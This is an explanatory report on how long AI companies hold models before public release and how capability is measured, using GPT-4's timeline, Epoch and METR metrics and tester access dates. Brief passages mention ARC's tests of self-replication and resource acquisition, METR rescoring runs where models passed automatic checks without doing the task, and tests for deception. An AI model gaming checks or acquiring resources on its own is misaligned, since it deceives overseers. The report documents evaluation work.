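# The gap between AI companies' internal models and their public ones, and the record of predictions about the next release

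## What happens between training an AI model and releasing it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. ChatGPT, a product of the American company OpenAI, runs on such models, and Anthropic, Google and others sell rival products. A company usually has a working version of a new model for some time before the public can use it. During that time, staff work with the model, invited outsiders test it, and the company sometimes demonstrates it. Everyone else judges the state of AI by the older models available to them.

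This makes it hard for outsiders to know how advanced the technology is, or to guess what the next release will bring. GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023, is a convenient example of the stages because the company described its preparation at some length, and several people who saw the model early have since talked about it.

### From pretraining to a product

Pretraining is the long first stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 learned to predict the next piece of text in a document, using data from the internet and data licensed from other companies. The data included right and wrong solutions to maths problems and statements from a wide range of ideologies. The result is a base model, which has most of the finished product's knowledge and skill but is awkward to use because it continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. Users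 have to phrase a prompt carefully to get an answer.

A company can know something about a model's ability before training ends. During the run, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. OpenAI built automatic tests partly to compare checkpoints during training, and it began some of its safety testing on early ones. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI's researchers also accurately predicted the model's final error rate at next-word prediction, based on much smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

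Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. OpenAI's main method for GPT-4 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers write examples of good replies, and the model learns to imitate them. The trainers also rank several replies to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those rankings to predict which reply a typical trainer would prefer. The company then adjusts the main model so that its replies score well with the reward model. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 based on the judgments of another copy of GPT-4, which used a written rubric to sort replies to sensitive requests into acceptable answers, proper refusals, evasive refusals and disallowed content.

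Post-training raises some scores but not others. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids popular falsehoods, the base model scored only slightly higher than the older GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model scored much higher. Post-training also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. When the base model assigned an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

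The behaviour that users notice first can change completely before release. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had learned to follow instructions but had few safeguards, with the version it launched. The early version would explain how to synthesise a dangerous chemical, but the launch version refused. The launch version was more willing to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version declined to help, while the launch version warned against smoking and then suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores. Someone who had tried only the early version would have misjudged how the product handled both requests.

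Internal and external testing overlap with post-training. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to chemistry. They tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model, then tested it again. Outside testers are therefore often examining a version that the company is about to replace.

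The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies risks from advanced AI, tested earlier versions of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI released. It found them ineffective at copying themselves to new computers and acquiring money and other resources without human help. ARC could not fine-tune the models, or train them further for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements are relevant to the abilities ARC tested. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version before anyone could judge it reliably. The company did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

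Regular use by staff is a separate stage, although it leaves less evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that its employees were already using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the output of AI systems. Such use doesn't necessarily change the model, but the company starts to benefit from it in practice, and employees learn what the model can do in ordinary work, not only in tests.

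Some partners get access at about the same time. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, recalled in the Microsoft Research podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that he was "pulled into the tent" and could then choose a few colleagues to join him. He tested GPT-4 on medical licensing exams and wrote a report of a couple of hundred pages, which he could show to hardly anyone. The first colleague he chose was Sébastien Bubeck, who had spent a year trying to prove, based on the models he could see, that models of this type could never reason. At a meeting with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, Bubeck presented a problem that he thought no such model could solve. Gates suggested trying it on GPT-4, which solved it on the spot.

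The three remaining stages are a preview, in which the company demonstrates or announces a system that the public cannot yet use; a limited release, in which selected organisations or users get access; and a release to everyone, in which anyone can use the model by signing up or paying. One model can be at all three stages on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it at once, software developers had to join a waiting list, and image input was still a preview, open to a single partner company.

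A model can also change after its release. OpenAI told developers that it would automatically move them to newer versions of GPT-4, but that they could keep using the launch version until 14 June 2023.

### The release gap and the capability gap

The release gap is the time between a model's first regular use inside the company and its release to everyone. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability, on a single date, between the company's best internal model and its best public one. A company could hold a model for a year and still have a small capability gap if the model were only slightly better than its predecessor.

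The size of the capability gap also depends on the test. Just before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's public model was GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, OpenAI placed GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of human test takers and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. On the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American school pupils take for university credit, GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 and GPT-3.5 got a 4. In a blind comparison of replies to ordinary user requests, human judges preferred GPT-4's reply on 70% of the requests.

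### How long was the gap for GPT-4?

OpenAI did not publish the date its staff began using GPT-4 regularly, so nobody outside the company can calculate its release gap exactly as defined above. Other dates are available, but the length of the gap depends on which one is chosen as the start.

The earliest firm date is the end of training. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022" but didn't give the day. The company also wrote that it had been working on its deployment plan since early that month.

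OpenAI gave Gates a demonstration soon afterwards, in the best-known case of an outsider seeing a model long before the public did. Gates had followed OpenAI since 2016 but doubted that language models could really learn a subject. He writes in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he challenged the company in mid-2022 to train an AI to pass the AP biology exam, including questions for which it had no specific training. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall. He expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

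In September 2022, the OpenAI team returned to show Bill Gates its model taking an AP Biology exam. The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest score. The group then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He considered the demonstration as important as his first sight of a graphical user interface in 1980.

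He later told Microsoft Research that the system was "an early version of GPT-4" and that the demonstration took place over dinner at his house. The one answer it got badly wrong involved mathematics. The model had done so well until then that the guests first thought they had made the mistake.

Accounts disagree about when the challenge and the demonstration took place. Gates's March 2023 essay, which Prakash reported on that month in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'* (2023), puts the demonstration in September 2022. Business Insider's *The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life* (2023), an article about an August 2023 episode of Gates's own podcast, puts it in August 2022, two months after the challenge. The article also calls the model ChatGPT, which did not yet exist as a product. A New York Times account excerpted in Bailey's *Ego, Fear and Money* gives the interval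 as five months, and Gates told Microsoft Research that it was about six. Five or six months before September is March or April, which is earlier than mid-2022, so the date of the challenge is less certain than that of the demonstration. The sources place the demonstration in August or September, and the essay is the better source because Gates wrote it within about half a year of the event.

The public first used GPT-4 without being told. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, that included a chatbot. Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 only after OpenAI announced the model. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft said that people who had used the Bing preview in the past five weeks had already tried "an early version of this powerful model". Windows Central's *GPT-4 was just announced* gives a version of the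 statement that refers to six weeks and adds that Microsoft had customised the model for search. Five weeks is the better figure, because the preview launched exactly five weeks before the announcement.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the technical name of the launch version, gpt-4-0314, includes the date. Access at first came with a subscription of $20 a month (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). This counts as release to everyone because anyone could subscribe. All the intervals in the table end on 14 March 2023. Where only the month of the starting event is known, the table counts from both the last and the first day of that month.

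| Starting point | Date | Time to release on 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, according to OpenAI | August 2022 | 195 to 225 days (about 6½ to 7½ months) |
| Demonstration, according to Gates's essay | September 2022 | 165 to 194 days (about 5½ to 6½ months) |
| Launch of the Bing preview | 7 February 2023 | 35 days |
| OpenAI's adversarial test of the launch version | 10 March 2023 | 4 days |

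"About seven months", "about six months" and "five weeks" are all defensible answers to the same question. OpenAI's own figure of six months instead measures the time the company spent on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. Counting the Bing preview as the release shortens the first two intervals by five weeks, and image input had still not been released in March.

It is also not certain which stage of GPT-4's training ended in August 2022. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck writes that OpenAI finished *pretraining* the model about seven months before release. OpenAI's phrase is "finished training", which could include post-training, and when the system card came out some readers wondered whether the public had received the August version. Buck's reading fits better with the rest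 of what OpenAI wrote, because much of the post-training drew on experts whom the company only began to recruit that month.

In a book introduction on the website of the investment firm Greylock, the investor Reid Hoffman describes asking GPT-4 in July 2022 how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a lightbulb. If he has the month right, people were already conversing with some version of GPT-4 before the August date. That version may have been a checkpoint from an unfinished run. Or pretraining may have ended earlier than Buck thinks, with August marking the end of a first round of post-training. OpenAI's documents don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the model kept changing after August, in both ability and behavior. The GPT-4 that Gates saw over dinner was therefore not quite the one that subscribers got in March.

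## How much better is each public version, and how often do new ones come?

GPT-4 was the best public model for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

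It is harder to measure how much better each new leader was, because a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, only separates models while some of them still fail. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. The company's Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That leaves little room on the test to measure the next model. Two measures try to get around this problem, one by linking many benchmarks together and the other by comparing models with the time people need for the same work.

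### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation starts from a large table of models' results on benchmarks and estimates three things from it at the same time: a capability for each model, a difficulty for each benchmark, and a slope for each benchmark. The formula that connects them is

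expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises past that point, the score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a shallow slope, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it needs only 13 more.

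Epoch AI calculates each benchmark's difficulty from models' results rather than deciding it in advance. A test gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other tests do badly on it. Models of neighbouring generations share some benchmarks, and these overlaps link the results across generations, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even though few tests suit both.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, with a 90% interval. It recalculates every score as new results arrive, so it warns that a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested that model. These shifts can affect comparisons between scores published in different months.

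Epoch AI estimates the trend by drawing a straight line through the models that set a record on their release. In data from 1 September 2026, the record among ordinary models rose by 6 points a year until early 2025. Among reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The line summarizes the trend well but is imprecise for any single release. For a record-setting model in early June 2026, it gives a score of 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 167. That 8-point range equals about seven months of progress.

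### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate. Then it connects the AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and runs it six times on each task. Staff look for runs in which the model passed the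 automatic check without really doing the task, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits another S-shaped curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire might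 finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

The horizon has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks than the original version, estimates a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and about 131 days for models released since 2023. The more recent rate is roughly sevenfold growth a year. The original version estimated 165 days for models released since 2023, with an interval that began at 129. Changing the tasks therefore shortened that estimate by about a fifth but barely changed the estimate for the whole period.

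METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied time horizons to areas beyond software, such as self-driving and operating a computer, using rougher data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly between areas.

METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but cautions against taking that number literally because there are few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements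 above 16 hours are unreliable. That is the last update METR lists, so we cannot yet learn much from time horizons about models from the second half of 2026.

The ECI holds up better because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests. According to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI began tracking 22 more benchmarks in about two months that summer, and seven of the latest additions feed into the index. Meanwhile, older tests stop being useful as models approach the maximum score. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists Anthropic's results for Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored 96.7%, which left little room to show improvement. On RiemannBench, which covers research topics in mathematics, Mythos 5 scored 55% and Opus 4.8 scored 34%.

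### Has progress sped up?

Progress has probably accelerated, at least in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results that were left out of the fit. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models that rose two to three times as fast. (For the time horizon, a straight line means steady doubling.) Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress jumped to a new steady rate or is still accelerating.

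More frequent releases could make progress look faster even if nothing else changed. Epoch AI allowed for this by filling in the days between records, and its main conclusions held.

The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not trained much for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that the other three measures lean towards subjects where a computer can check the answer, and the newer training methods work best in those subjects.

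The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models between those two dates. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's newer data to estimate that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since the start of 2024, compared with 3.3-fold a year in METR's original estimate. The newer trend is based on fewer models than one that starts in 2019, and the post predicts that growth will slow.

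The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, almost the same as METR's 131. Epoch AI got its conversion by comparing the two measures, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The periods also differ.

### How often new versions appear

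Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts 21 major releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025, and 55 in the first seven months of 2026. An AI tool compiled the page from a public tracker of ten companies, and Keenable does not check such pages, so the numbers need a second source.

Epoch AI's September data list 230 models with an ECI score and a release date. Counting them by year gives a different result. The table also includes a stricter count from *The Release Clock*, by the newsletter writer Segreto, which covers only the flagship models of seven companies.

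| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable, ten companies | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 (to 31 July) |
| Segreto, flagships only | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 (to 30 June) |
| Epoch AI, all models with a score | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 (to 13 August) |
| of which OpenAI | 4 | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| of which Anthropic | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| of which Google | 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Models that set a new overall record | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

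Epoch AI's total hardly grew between 2024 and 2025. Its list leaves out models with fewer than four usable benchmark results, and the first Claude, from March 2023, is missing. The 2023 figure also includes many small models from universities and start-ups, often in several sizes. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, the count rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2025. So the leading companies released models three to four times as often, which is consistent with Keenable's numbers, but the field as a whole did not.

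Only 18 of these 230 releases set a new record, and many of the others were smaller, cheaper versions. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 161, 159 and 156. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, and the second scored slightly lower than the first. Some new versions mainly reduce cost. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% less cost per task.

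New records became more frequent in 2024 and have stayed frequent. After GPT-4, nearly a year passed without one, and then 17 were set by June 2026. Keenable also gives the average gap between records on another index, taken over five records at a time. That average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

### Why each step looks small

If the record rises by 14 points a year and a new model breaks it every seven weeks, the average step is about 2 points. On a benchmark with the slope of WeirdML, a 2-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 54%, a difference that most users would never notice. A 14-point gain would raise it from 50% to 75%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the same gains would raise it to 60% and 95% respectively. Someone who tries a new model once a year therefore sees a much larger improvement each time than someone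 who tries every version.

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, and GPT-4 followed 33 months later. (Segreto gives 29 months, but that is the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5.) Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, but only 2.5 points above the previous record holder, OpenAI's o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier. Nine models, including o3-pro, had held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from people who were looking at the smaller gain.

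Versions came faster still in 2026. These are the scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
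| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 overlap almost entirely, so we can't tell from the ECI with any confidence that Opus 4.7 was better. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, however, the score rose 6.6 points in less than six months, a rate of 14 points a year, which is the same as the trend. The one large jump, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 within two weeks, came because Fable 5 started a separate line of models, and the Opus line had nearly caught up by late July.

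The pattern continued in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and took the lead. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it, and GPT-5.6 Sol was four points behind (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from Sol's 65.7%, and took about 47% less time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task.

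Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Fable 5.1 scored 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch AI's data, lists the record as 174 and GPT-4's score as 122. GPT-4 had 126 in the September data, so the scale has changed, and subtracting Fable 5's 162.5 from 174 would exaggerate the progress since June.

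### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) shows how much improvement a year of such steps can bring. It consists of real freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and animation, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good.

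When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of its projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported the highest result yet, 41.3% at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

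The results fit steady, fast improvement at least as well as a sudden leap in the summer. The success rate rose 13 percentage points in the first seven or eight months and 25 in the next five, but percentage points understate progress at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where a model can improve a great deal before it passes many projects. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, are a better guide. They rose from about 1 to 39 at the start to 1 to 5 with Fable 5 and 1 to 1.4 with Fable 5.2, which is growth of roughly 30% a month in both periods, measured between release dates.

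The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolding for the 2026 models than the first agents had, so some of the early gain came from the surrounding software rather than the models. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects.

### Do benchmarks overstate practical gains?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three good reasons to suspect that they do. Test designers often aim at what earlier models could not do, with little reference to what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. METR found something similar in its own work. Models did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic check graded it.

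A single score can also hide what a model is good at. In September GPT-6 Astra led the ECI and set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics version, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so one scale of difficulty can't fit both people and AI. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that reducing ability to one number oversimplifies it.

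The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, where Hong and colleagues gave six models eleven tasks that staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the November models tested, including the two with the highest ECI scores, reached the standard expected of an employee.

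Meeting two-thirds of the requirements is often not enough to be useful, since someone still has to find and fix the rest. The objection is therefore right about the level of ability, as a model that gets nearly everything right in an exam may be a poor employee. It is a much weaker argument about the speed of improvement. The RLI uses paid projects and human judges, which avoids most of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe, and its best score rose sixteenfold in about a year. In an earlier attempt at Epoch AI to automate one researcher's job, the AI failed every task in a smaller set. Progress in games also seems fast. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

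How much improvement a user notices depends on the work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. The RLI, on which Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5, consists of such tasks.

Freelance projects also come with a written brief, whereas an employee relies on years of conversations and on knowing how colleagues like things done. This difference may be why the same models do well on the RLI and still disappoint at Epoch AI. The models may also be poor at picking up such knowledge on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI had models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and found little sign that they improved with practice.

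## How long do companies have a model before the public can use it?

For recent models, the release gap seems to range from a few weeks to about three months, compared with about seven months for GPT-4. These figures are rough because companies rarely say when their staff started using a model. Of the twelve models in the table below, only Claude Mythos Preview has a firm date for the start of internal use, and Anthropic never released it to everyone, so outsiders can't calculate an exact release gap for any of the twelve.

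### What the companies have disclosed

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff first got access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Because the model had shown signs of unusually strong abilities during training, the company first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, the first such review Anthropic had held before internal use. On 7 April, 42 days after staff got the model, Anthropic opened it to a few partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, also puts the interval at six weeks or more, and describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models.

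The general public had to wait until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was newer and slightly stronger, but it passed most cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so for those tasks the public still had nothing comparable to what staff had used in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, describes employees using a near-final version for research and programming, but gives no dates.

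Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the next model in the line, on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives its knowledge cutoff, the approximate date of the newest material it learned from, as June. The finished model can't have existed before then, so staff had it for three months at most, though they may have used an earlier checkpoint before that.

Other documents confirm internal use without saying when it began. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, collects several examples from system cards. Anthropic gave staff a series of Opus 4.6 snapshots late in training, and a growing number of employees used the model. It also used versions of Opus 4.7 substantially before release, and OpenAI mentions internal use of a version of GPT-5.5 that was not yet final. Pistillo also says GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release, a figure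 apparently based on the time OpenAI said it spent on safety work.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) identified the first group as members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that businesses would get it first. The limited release was therefore planned to last only days, but OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't give the date staff began using Astra, so we can't tell from it how long the company had used the model by then.

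### The dates side by side

The table also draws on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's compilation of outside testers' access dates. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, which miclchen spot-checked and corrected. The compilation quotes company and tester documents for most of its dates.

The dates in the table were stated by companies or testers unless marked as inferred. "At least" means the interval is counted from when an outsider got access, so the true gap is probably longer.

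| Model | Earliest internal date | First outside access | Release to everyone | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | From August 2022 (inferred from the recruitment of testers) | 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months from the end of training | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | No firm date | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | At least 9 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024, training (inferred) | No firm date | 20 June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months (inferred) | Amodei |
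| o1-preview | November 2023, Q* project (inferred) | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9½ to 10½ months from Q*; at least 9 days from outside access | Buck, miclchen |
| GPT-5 | No firm date | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No firm date | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Late in training, no day given | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | miclchen, Pistillo |
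| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, limited release (some testers had it earlier) | Never | 42 days to limited release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release, no day given | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days | miclchen, Pistillo |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before release, no day given | Before release, no day given | 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 or later (inferred) | Before release, no day given | 1 September 2026 | At most about 3 months (inferred) | Anthropic |
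| GPT-6 Astra | No firm date | 3 September 2026, limited release | Within days of 3 September 2026 (inferred) | Unknown | OpenAI |

The longest interval is for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it is also one of the least reliable. Buck writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the press reported on an OpenAI research project called Q*. At that point OpenAI may have had only a promising research result, not a model that staff could use every day, so ten months may be closer to the age of the method than to the release gap. But the project may have begun well before the press heard of it. The ten months end in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview to subscribers. It released the full o1 in December.

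The date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet between 9 and 12 months earlier. That would put training between late January and late April 2024, two to five months before the model's release in June. But Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same name in October 2024, and Amodei didn't say which one he meant. If he meant the upgrade, the interval was six to nine months. He also didn't say whether "training" included post-training.

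### What testers' access shows

Testers' records are useful because they often include exact dates. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it must have had a working version at least four weeks before the public did.

Testers had much less time with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had one week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long.

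Outside tests often last about a week. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and later tested Opus 4.5 for eight days. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card lists 15 days of testing by METR, but METR reports three weeks.

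Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Among the recent cases that miclchen lists, the longest documented period between a tester's first access and release was exactly 20 working days, for GPT-5. METR's own evaluation was shorter.

These records give only a lower bound on the release gap, because a company has to build a model before it can share it, and staff have usually tried it by then. The true gap can be far longer. METR got o1-mini 15 days before its release and o1-preview only nine days before, although the research behind them was at least nine months old. Anthropic's staff were using snapshots of Opus 4.6 late in its training, but nobody outside the company can tell how long that was before Apollo first got access.

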